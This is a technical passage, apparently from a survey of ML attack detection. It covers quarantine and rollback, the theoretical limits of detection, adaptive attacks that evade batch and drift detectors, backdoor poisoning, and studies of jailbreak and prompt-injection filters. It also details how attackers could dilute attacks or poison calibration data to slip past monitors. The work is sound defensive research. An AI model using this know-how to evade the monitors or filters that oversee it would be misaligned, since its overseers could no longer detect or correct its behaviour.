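An operator can reduce the risk by delaying the decision to learn. Many systems for data streams use two levels of alarm. After a warning, they store recent inputs and train a replacement model in the background, then deploy it only if a stronger alarm follows. FiUni applies the same idea with a shorter delay by requiring two matching batches.

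The evidence for this kind of quarantine mainly concerns noise. A coherent fake task will still look coherent after a week in storage. The delay is useful if the operator spends it getting independent evidence, such as expert labels for a sample of the inputs or confirmation that a clinic has changed its scanner. The operator can also filter the stored data. Yudin and colleagues did this with their noise test for backdoors, although legitimate new traffic came close to their threshold.

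A trial update trains a copy of the model and checks it before deployment. The check should use trusted labelled data from before the change, since data from the new task may be poisoned. Experiments by Pawlak and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, suggest how large a drop in accuracy such a check could detect. With Learning without Forgetting (LwF), accuracy on the earlier tasks was 39.8% after a clean fourth task, 32.5% if half of the new task's classes were blurred, and 21.2% if all of them were.

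Even clean training makes a model forget some of what it knew, so the operator has to know how much forgetting is normal. A check of average accuracy would also miss a backdoor. The task-vector detector can serve as a second check and needs no old data, but it missed 40% of BAIT attacks at its standard threshold.

Mixing trusted old examples into the training data can limit the damage from an attack that the checks miss. When Pawlak and colleagues stored 2,000 images, the BAIT attack barely affected the other CIFAR-10 tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on earlier tasks and rose by 0.5 on later ones. They caution that their setup guarantees that the stored images are clean, which a real system may not. Hu and Duan found that iCaRL, which stores examples, did better than elastic weight consolidation when attacks were rare and shifted, but much worse when they were frequent.

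Rollback restores a saved version of the model after an alarm. Hu and Duan provide the best evidence for it here, because they measured accuracy after the system had discarded suspicious updates. Pawlak and colleagues propose rollback too, but they mainly evaluate detection of the poison. The saved version must predate the attack, so an operator whose alarms may come late needs to keep older versions as well. The full form of task-to-task verification also stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or 300 million for only 10,000 weights, though approximations reduce this to a multiple of $p$.

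After a rollback, the operator should keep the data that caused it. If labels later show that the task was legitimate, the operator can train on that data again instead of waiting for the same customers or patients to return.

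## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections were measured on attacks designed without considering the detector. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it, usually escape detection more often. Their escape rate depends on how closely attackers can imitate benign inputs while still achieving their goal.

### How far imitation can go

Let $B_m$ be the distribution of batches of $m$ inputs from some benign source, and $A_m$ the distribution of batches from an attacker. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set $R$ of batches:

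$$\|A_m-B_m\|_{TV}=\sup_R\,|A_m(R)-B_m(R)|$$

Any test amounts to a choice of $R$, the batches that set off the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is $B_m(R)$ and its miss rate is $1-A_m(R)$, so

$$\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}=1-\big(A_m(R)-B_m(R)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\|A_m-B_m\|_{TV}$$

The best possible test reaches this bound. Gabetni and colleagues applied this classical result to single images, and *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) also uses it. The test raises an alarm whenever the batch is more probable under the attacker's distribution than under the benign one. Operators rarely know the attacker's distribution, so real tests usually do worse.

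Suppose the total variation distance between benign and adversarial data is 0.01 for a single input. If inputs are independent, the distance for a batch is at most the sum of the distances for its members, as Kontorovich (2024) explains in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. For ten inputs, the distance is therefore at most 0.1, and any test's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 0.9. A test that flags 5% of benign batches can catch at most 15% of the attacker's batches.

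Dilution alone can make the distance this small. If 1% of the inputs in a stream come from an attacker, the distance per input is at most 0.01, however strange those inputs look.

Larger batches help the detector, but how much depends on how the attacker's images differ from benign ones. Suppose the only difference is that 1% of the attacker's images carry a mark that benign images never have. The distance is 0.01 for one image and 0.63 for 100, because a batch of 100 attacker's images has a 63% chance of containing the mark. Suppose instead that the only difference is that 50.5% of the attacker's images are dark, compared with 49.5% of benign ones. The distance for one image is again 0.01, but for 100 images it is at most 0.1, and reaching 0.63 takes about 8,000 images.

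*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases up to a constant factor. Halving the share of marked images doubles the number of images a test needs, and halving the difference in brightness quadruples it.

If an attacker can reproduce a benign distribution exactly, the distance is zero for batches of any size. A test that flags 5% of benign batches then also flags 5% of the attacker's, and intent cannot be inferred from the inputs alone. This is nearly the case for the thief and the honest customer described earlier, who both send school maths problems to a language model.

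### What the attacker has to change

Exact imitation is useless to someone who wants the model to fail. If the attacker's inputs had the same distribution as the benign ones, and the same correct answers, the model would get just as many of them right. Taking $R$ to be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, the definition of total variation distance implies that

$$\text{error rate on the attacker's inputs}-\text{error rate on benign inputs}\ \le\ \|A_1-B_1\|_{TV}$$

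If the model gets 5% of benign inputs and 60% of the attacker's inputs wrong, the distance per input is at least 0.55. With ten independent inputs, an alarm at three or more mistakes would then have false-alarm and miss rates of about 1% each.

However, counting mistakes requires labels. The inequality guarantees that the two distributions differ, but an operator may not be able to find the difference in unlabelled inputs. PQ learning avoids part of this problem by abstaining wherever the training data leave the correct answer in doubt, so it does not need to identify the attacker.

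The constraint strongly limits an attacker who wants many mistakes quickly from a model that is accurate on benign inputs. An attacker who needs only one mistake is limited much less, because one mistake in 10,000 inputs requires a distance of only 0.0001. Someone copying the model needs only its ordinary answers, not mistakes, and someone poisoning training data with false labels can leave the inputs unchanged.

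The constraint also weakens when the benign inputs are difficult. Suppose a classifier misreads 60% of the images from a new scanner. An attacker who causes the same error rate may need inputs that are far from the reference set, but the inequality no longer requires them to differ from the new scanner's images. This is a serious problem for an operator trying to find the cause of a shift, because the attacker's inputs only have to resemble the data from some plausible benign change, not the old data.

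### Detecting attacks and resisting them

For small perturbations of single images, detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The proof starts from a detector that either gives an image a label or rejects it. The detector is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never has to reject, and that withstands attacks of half the size:

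1. Run the detector on the image, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that label.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is eight brightness steps and the attacker has changed each pixel by at most four. The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the original and the original is within four steps of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within four steps of the altered one, and therefore within eight of the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts in that range, so the classifier gives the right answer. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

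A converse construction turns a robust classifier into a detector for attacks twice as large as those the classifier withstands. Both constructions require a search that would take far too long with a real neural network. But neither needs more training data than the model it starts from, so the result is useful for checking published claims.

Tramèr reviewed 14 detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a 20% false alarm rate, a 19% miss rate and a 5% classification error on clean images. Even if these errors never overlapped, it would handle 56% of images correctly under attack. The best known classifier was correct on only 10% of images, against attacks half as large.

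Such a result could be a breakthrough, but Tramèr thinks it more likely that the tests were too weak. He argues that allowing a robust classifier to be extremely slow may not make it easier to build, because a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. Researchers have also since broken many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues did with CADet. The detector in the example had faced an adaptive attack, so how informative an adaptive test is depends on the strength of the attack. Mathematically proven defences avoid this uncertainty, and their results for detection and classification match closely. The best proven classifier in the comparison handled 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by 4/255, and a proven detector handled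 37% correctly at 8/255.

The reduction does not show how hard it is to detect an attacked batch. The proof still holds if 50 images are treated as a single input with 50 labels, but the detector must then reject every batch in which the attacker has caused even one mistake, which batch tests are not claimed to do. USAD, for instance, missed most batches of 50 when one image in 20 was adversarial. A batch test can therefore work well against concentrated attacks without implying a breakthrough in classification.

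The reduction also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. It therefore does not cover adversarial patches, which alter a connected area of an image, when their size is measured by the number of altered pixels.

### USAD under adaptive attack

USAD combines the spread of a batch's features (VD) with their response to random noise (PCD). Its designers tested it with a version of PGD designed to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low. They ran a separate attack against each statistic and against the combination. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that each test detected when every image was adversarial and no pixel changed by more than 4/255.

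| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 20 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| VD | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

VD, the stronger statistic against ordinary PGD, lost most of its power. According to *USAD*, an attacker can suppress the change in spread but finds it harder to make the features stable without weakening the attack. VD alone had done best against heavily diluted attacks in the earlier comparison, but here the combination did better than either statistic alone, perhaps because the attacker had to keep both low at once. An operator who expects the attacker to know the test therefore has good reason to keep PCD as well.

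Results were much less favourable in a second test, which used an adaptive version of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. With 50 adversarial images in the batch, USAD detected 44.8% of batches and PCD detected 41.5%. PFD, a recent detector that tests each image separately, flagged none of the images when the same attack targeted it, so combining its results over a batch would not have helped.

Differences in the size of the pixel changes probably explain much of the gap between the two tests. PGD can change every pixel by the full amount allowed, while CW keeps the total change small. That total is commonly measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a PGD attack at 4/255 can reach 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the adaptive CW attack averaged 0.072, about a twelfth as much.

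USAD also detects small changes less reliably when the attacker isn't targeting it. With 50 images, it detected every batch attacked with ordinary PGD at 4/255, 93% at 2/255, and 66% at 1/255. It detected 53% of batches attacked with ordinary CW at 1/255, not far above the 45% for the adaptive version. The experiments do not separate the effect of smaller changes from the effect of targeting the detector.

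The adaptive CW attack may be harder to carry out in practice than these figures suggest. On the same 0-to-1 scale, it changes each pixel by an average of about a third of a brightness step, and saving the image in an ordinary eight-bit format would round much of that away.

A detection rate of 45% is still well above the false-alarm rate of 5%. If batches were independent, an attacker who sent five would escape detection about 5% of the time. But an honest user who sent five batches would trigger at least one false alarm about 23% of the time, so repeated testing requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the detection rate.

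Attackers who knew neither the protected model nor the detector did much worse. When the USAD team prepared attacks using three other networks, USAD detected every batch.

### Changes that a drift detector never sees

Many drift detectors test whether a recent window of data differs from an earlier reference window, and some changes escape them because of which windows they compare. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that for each common version of this design, there are streams whose distribution changes without ever setting off an alarm, even with unlimited data. If the reference window keeps growing, such changes can occur only at the start of the stream.

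A weekly cycle is a harmless example of a blind spot. Two neighbouring one-week windows each contain five working days and two weekend days, whichever day they start, so their average distributions are the same and no distance measure can detect a difference. Hinder and colleagues show more generally that these blind spots depend on the choice of windows, not on the distance measure.

They tested the theory with a permutation MMD test on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, and the results matched their predictions with one exception. A detector with two sliding windows usually missed the change in a periodic stream, with a lowest p-value between 0.27 and 0.39. A detector whose reference window kept growing gave a p-value of 0.00 on the same kind of stream.

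Combining detectors with different windows can remove blind spots they do not share. Block-based detectors, which look for any change within a single window, do not have this weakness.

Operators can also use a blind spot deliberately. In a water network, pressure varies with daily and weekly demand, and these cycles can hide a leak. The detector responded to weekends when it used one-day windows, but lengthening the windows to a week made it respond mainly to the leak. It would then also ignore any other change that averages out over a week.

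A fixed, clean reference set limits what an attacker can hide in this way. If a kind of attacked image never occurs in the reference distribution, any window containing such images has a different average distribution. The attacker can therefore hide only changes that rearrange the kinds of data the reference set already covers. Detectors whose reference window moves with the stream, such as MCD-DD, lack this protection.

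The argument also assumes the test can detect every difference between two distributions. Hinder and colleagues point out that feature-by-feature KS tests miss changes in how features vary together, and that attackers can fool the deep networks that compute features.

### Attacks on malware drift detectors

An attacker may have to evade two models with different criteria for what counts as normal. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a classifier labels programs as malicious or benign, and a drift detector ranks them by how unusual they look. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs out of about 4,100 or 6,200, depending on the dataset. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector ranks it outside the top 500.

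The attacker in the study knew 10% of the training data and had no direct access to either model. Larger changes to the malware generally worked better against the classifier alone, and on one dataset they raised the success rate from 78% to 100%. When the attacker also had to evade CADE, which measures distance from known classes, making large changes even larger could reduce overall success. The changes produced patterns absent from the training data, and CADE ranked the altered programs as more unusual.

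Transcendent, the other drift detector in the study, responded differently. It judges a program by its distance from a decision boundary, compared with the distances of known programs. Altered malware that looks unusual to CADE because it is far from the benign programs in CADE's feature space can also be far on the benign side of Transcendent's boundary, where it looks typical. An operator therefore cannot infer how well a drift detector resists attack from tests of the classifier, or even from tests of another drift detector.

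The researchers also tested a backdoor attack that added correctly labelled benign programs containing the attacker's trigger to the training data. Adding more of these poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful overall. CADE's network has to reconstruct its inputs, so it must keep different poisoned programs apart, and there is limited space near the centre of the benign class. As the network spread them out, malware with the trigger also moved away from that centre.

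In one experiment, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 doubled the malware's average distance from the benign centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger network, the corresponding distance fell slightly, so operators cannot rely on this effect for protection. An attacker who knows which drift detector is in use can also plan around it, and could avoid the large changes or heavy poisoning that failed here.

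## False alarms when benign inputs keep changing

A detector can become unreliable even when no one is attacking the model. Operators usually set its threshold at launch, using the benign inputs they have collected. The false-alarm rate they chose holds only while later benign inputs resemble those inputs.

### Tests of exact equality

The permutation tests in earlier sections check whether the reference set and the query batch come from exactly the same distribution. In a deployed system they almost never do, because customers buy new phones, seasons change and a hospital's patients get older. If such a change affects the features at all, a test that is sensitive to it will correctly flag a difference in distribution once the batch is large enough.

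Suppose a benign change moves the average of one feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. A one-sided test comparing the averages of a reference sample and a new batch of equal size, at the 5% level, would flag 13% of batches with 50 inputs, 26% with 200, 72% with 1,000 and nearly all with 5,000. The tests on CIFAR-10.1 showed the same pattern. Better encoders and more sensitive statistics have a similar effect, so improvements in shift detection can cause more alarms over benign shifts.

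The remote-sensing comparison by Almansour and Tonguz used only benign shifts, because the new aerial photographs came from collections that covered other places and used other equipment. Larger windows detected these shifts more often, so they would give an operator looking for attacks more false alarms.

The effect of window size also depended on the test, the network that supplied the features and the new collection. A window small enough to avoid a false alarm on one benign shift may therefore still produce one on the next. Small windows also require more tests. A system that receives 64,000 images a day has to test 4,000 windows of 16 images but only 1,000 windows of 64.

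### Tolerating a small distance

Closeness testing replaces the question "are these distributions equal?" with "are they further apart than I am willing to accept?" For a distance $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ d(P,Q)\le\varepsilon,\qquad H_1:\ d(P,Q)>\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, this is an ordinary two-sample test. Most earlier work on closeness testing dealt with distributions over a finite list of values. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, extended it to data such as images, using a rescaled version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

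$$\mathrm{NAMMD}(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{4K-\|\mu_P\|^2-\|\mu_Q\|^2}$$

Here $K$ is the largest value the kernel can take, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and $\|\mu_P\|^2$ is the average similarity between two random inputs from $P$. In the four-point example from the section on feature spaces, the similarities within the two sets were 0.9 and 0.8, and MMD squared was 0.7. The rescaled distance is $0.7/(4-0.9-0.8)$, or about 0.30. The rescaling gives tightly clustered sets a larger distance than loosely scattered sets with the same MMD, because the tightly clustered sets were easier to tell apart in the paper's experiments.

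A permutation test cannot supply the threshold. Shuffling the inputs shows which values arise when both sets come from one distribution, but the null hypothesis now allows them to differ. A threshold from shuffling would usually be too low and would flag shifts that the operator wants to tolerate. Zhou and colleagues instead use a normal approximation, and raise an alarm when the estimated distance exceeds

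$$\varepsilon+z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs in each set, $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the noise, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\hat\sigma=0.5$, the threshold is 0.167 for 150 inputs and 0.107 for 15,000. It approaches the tolerance as the sets grow, whereas the threshold of an equality test approaches zero. In large samples, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ for every shift within the tolerance. The method assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't directly suit video frames or several scans of one patient.

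The hard part is choosing $\varepsilon$. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable, such as ImageNet and another dataset on which ImageNet models still work well. If no such pair exists, they suggest adding more and more noise to the reference inputs and using the largest amount the operator considers negligible.

They tried the first approach on a ResNet-50 classifier and four variants of ImageNet, with samples of 150 images. One variant set the tolerance, and the test checked whether another was further from the original. The results matched the order of the classifier's losses in accuracy, which the paper gives as 53 percentage points for sketches, 56 for artistic renditions, 75 for ImageNet-V2 and 83 for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The ImageNet-V2 figure is surprising because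 its makers, who tried to replicate the original test set, reported losses of only 11 to 14 points. If the 75 points came from an error such as mismatched labels, the test placed a mild shift further from the original than artistic renditions, and the experiment would be poor evidence that the distance tracks harm.

An acceptable pair also describes only a past shift. A hospital could set its tolerance using images from two versions of its scanner's software, then buy a scanner whose images differ much more. The hospital would get an alarm on every batch and have to decide again, without labels, whether to raise the tolerance.

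Attackers benefit from the tolerance too. If a share $\eta$ of the inputs comes from an attacker and the rest still follow the reference distribution, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)$$

where $A$ is the distribution of the attacker's inputs. Suppose a batch made up entirely of attacked images has an MMD squared of 0.5 and the operator tolerates 0.01. An attacker who supplies up to 14% of the traffic then stays within the tolerance, and larger batches will not help. An equality test would eventually detect the attack. The tolerance also does nothing to separate causes, since MMD with contrastive features flagged unfamiliar plants about as readily as attacked photographs. A tolerance wide enough for the plants would probably let those attacks through.

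### One attack in a thousand windows

In the earlier example with one attack in 1,000 batches, about nine in ten alarms were false even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a system tests 1,000 windows a day and one is attacked, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms a day and at most one true alarm. A 10% rate produces about 100 false alarms.

A mild benign shift can double the false-alarm rate. In *USAD*, the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches nearly doubled it for one of the two statistics.

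For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. A permutation test with $B$ random splits cannot produce a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so it needs at least 999 splits to reach that rate. With the 100 splits that USAD uses, the strictest workable threshold still allows about ten false alarms a day. A stricter threshold also reduces the test's power, so the operator would need larger windows or stronger evidence from each input.

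Many false alarms may also share a cause. If a software update changes every image, most windows will trigger an alarm until somebody updates the detector, and a real attack during that time will be hard to notice.

### Testing the same stream repeatedly

An operator who runs an independent test every hour at the 5% level has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm a day, even if the inputs haven't changed.

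Repeatedly checking a growing dataset causes a related problem, because each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of zeros and ones and computed a standard lower confidence bound on its average, with an error rate of 10%. The bound was wrong about that often when they computed it once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon rose well above 10%.

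One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability $\alpha$ among the tests, for example by running test $i$ at significance level $6\alpha/(\pi^2i^2)$. These levels never add up to more than $\alpha$, however long monitoring continues. With $\alpha=5\%$, the tenth test gets a level of 0.03%, so detecting a real change at that point requires very strong evidence. These levels are stricter than necessary because successive tests share most of their data and tend to produce the same false alarms.

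Sequential tests accumulate evidence without dividing the error in advance. One version works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each new input, places a bet that would be fair if the inputs were not changing. If $S_t$ is the amount after $t$ inputs, a result called Ville's inequality guarantees that

$$\Pr\big(S_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some}\ t\big)\le\alpha$$

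An operator who raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm from an unchanging stream, however often they check.

A conformal test martingale is a common way to place the bets. It ranks each input by how unusual it is among the inputs so far and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If the inputs are not changing, all p-values are equally likely. A simple bet multiplies the money by $0.5/\sqrt p$, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would turn one unit into 25 and set off the alarm.

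This solves the problem of repeated testing but not benign shift, because the guarantee covers only a stream that doesn't change. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts in the share of one class. A rise from 10% to 45% reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly, while a rise from 50% to 85% reduced it a lot. The martingales responded similarly to both, even though their scores used the true labels. Only sharp changes were detected consistently. The martingales' evidence can also shrink after a change, because later inputs are ranked against data that includes the changed ones. Tracking the error rate directly, as described earlier, avoids these problems but needs labels.

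### Thresholds that do not carry over

The clearest recent evidence on changing benign inputs comes from language-model filters that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a threshold set on curated prompts keeps its false-alarm rate on prompts from real users.

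Three of the five detectors in the study rely on labelled examples. MTK compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same 1,600 prompts. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of labelled safe and unsafe prompts. The paper doesn't list the other two, HiddenDetect and windowed perplexity, as relying on labelled examples. HiddenDetect examines the model's hidden states, and windowed perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model.

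The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on benign prompts from two collections of real chatbot traffic, ToxicChat and WildChat. The table gives the results for the language model Llama-2. The last two columns show the share of attacks detected, averaged over 12 jailbreak families, with the threshold set on Dolly and with one set on ToxicChat.

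| Detector | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Across four language models, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended 5%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. Windowed perplexity, which is not trained on labels, also flagged 12% to 17% of the real prompts.

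Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4% on other prompts from the same collection, but it also reduced detection, as the table shows. SAA attacks add a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for these attacks but detected 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. It detected all of them at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. The attacks had similar scores, just below the threshold, so a small adjustment to the threshold for a change in benign traffic could determine whether MTK caught nearly all of them or very few.

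The results were worse at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is still high when attacks are rare. At that rate, no detector that uses the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The attackers in the study used published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, studied filters for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to override the instructions that an application has given its language model. They trained three detectors on the benchmark's labelled prompts and also tested two injection detectors and two general safety classifiers trained by other developers. None of the seven works from unlabelled inputs alone, but their errors show that benign prompts can cause false alarms when they share features with attacks.

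The strongest of the three detectors, a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa-v3-FT, flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but 31% of benign prompts about security, instructions or related topics, taken from public collections. The highest false-alarm rate, 92%, came when the researchers put text resembling a system instruction in front of benign prompts from a deliberately difficult set. The detector flagged 38% of that set without the prefix, so the rate with the prefix might be lower for ordinary prompts. Still, a company could cause this sort of shift overnight by adding a standard instruction to every message its users send.

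A change of subject could also cause false alarms. A simpler detector based on word frequencies flagged none of the benign medical texts in the benchmark, but 25% of the legal ones.

Shire and Kim tried three remedies:

- They tried every threshold. None kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. In one training run, 32% of the difficult benign prompts had scores of at least 0.9, far from any reasonable threshold.
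- They used temperature scaling, which makes a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy more closely. It improved the probabilities but left the false-alarm rate unchanged. The method never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot move a benign prompt below an attack.
- They added 419 difficult benign prompts to the training data. False alarms on similar specially written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the prompts from public collections they only went from 31.4% to 31.0%.

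In the third result, preparing a detector with examples of benign shifts almost eliminated false alarms on inputs like those examples but did not reduce them on other inputs about similar topics. Shire and Kim did not test whether examples from the public collections would have worked better.

They also calculated what share of alarms would be correct on ordinary traffic. If one prompt in ten were an injection, 89% of DeBERTa-v3-FT's alarms would be correct. If one in 1,000 were, the share would fall to 7%, or about 13 false alarms for each correct one. At that same rate, the share for DistilBERT, another detector they trained, would be 3.8%.

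### Keeping the reference set up to date

A fixed reference set eventually stops matching normal conditions, as did the mammography threshold that developers set on images from around 2016. Updating the set from recent traffic addresses this, but it also lets whoever sends that traffic influence the set.

Suppose a monitor stores the average value of a feature and raises an alarm when a batch average differs from it by more than 1. After each batch that passes, the monitor replaces the stored value with 90% of the old value plus 10% of the batch average. An attacker who controls whole batches could always send an average 0.9 above the stored value, and a gradual benign drift could produce the same sequence. Each batch would pass and raise the stored value by 0.09. After 100 batches, the stored value would have risen by 9 without an alarm, and the monitor would pass batches that it would have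 flagged at the start.

Keeping the original reference set alongside the moving one limits this. If the operator also raised an alarm whenever a batch was more than 3 units from the original average, the attack would trigger it after about 25 batches. But a benign drift would trigger it too, and the limit of 3 is another tolerance to choose.

The threshold needs the same protection. If an operator sets it so that 5% of recent inputs exceed it, and an attacker has supplied 4% of those inputs with extremely high scores, the threshold will flag only about 1% of benign inputs. It will also let subtler attacks through. In the MTK and SAA example, detection fell from 100% to 11.4% as the false-alarm rate went from 7.6% to 5.4%. On those figures, an attacker could have moved the threshold that far by planting high-scoring prompts as 2.3% of the calibration data.

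Recalibration is therefore safest on recent inputs that somebody has checked. Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that recalibration helps, showing that it restored MTK's false-alarm rate. They also found that thresholds transferred imperfectly between ToxicChat and WildChat, but better than from Dolly to either. An operator who cannot use their own traffic would do better to use benign data from a similar service than a set of curated examples.

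Changing the reference examples has less predictable effects than changing the threshold. In one experiment, the team replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with prompts resembling the SAA attack and then set a new threshold. On the language model Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another language model, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Because an update meant to catch one new attack can weaken the detector against attacks it used to catch, operators need to repeat the whole evaluation after each update.

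*WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that extends conformal test martingales with weights, which let it adapt automatically to mild changes in the inputs while still controlling false alarms. When a change is too large for this, the monitor reports either that the relation between inputs and labels has changed or that the inputs are too far outside the earlier data to adapt to. The first diagnosis needs labels. Neither diagnosis identifies an attacker, because a legitimate new task could also bring inputs unlike any seen before. An attacker who stayed within the range of mild changes might also influence how the monitor adapts.

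Replacing the encoder is more abrupt because it changes every feature. Distances computed with the old encoder no longer apply, and neither do the thresholds and kernel widths based on them. In the earlier comparison of edited photographs, switching from CLIP to DINOv3 reversed which of two image tools seemed closer to real photographs. Detectors such as USAD and DriftLens take their features from the deployed classifier, so retraining the classifier to handle a benign shift also changes the detector's scores.

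The operator can limit the disruption by storing the original reference inputs as well as their features, then running those inputs through the new encoder and computing new thresholds before switching over. This restores the false-alarm rate on those inputs but may not restore detection power. MTK used a separate threshold for each language model, each set on real-user prompts for a 5% false-alarm rate. With the published settings, it detected every SAA attack on Mistral but only 0.2% of them on Llama-3.
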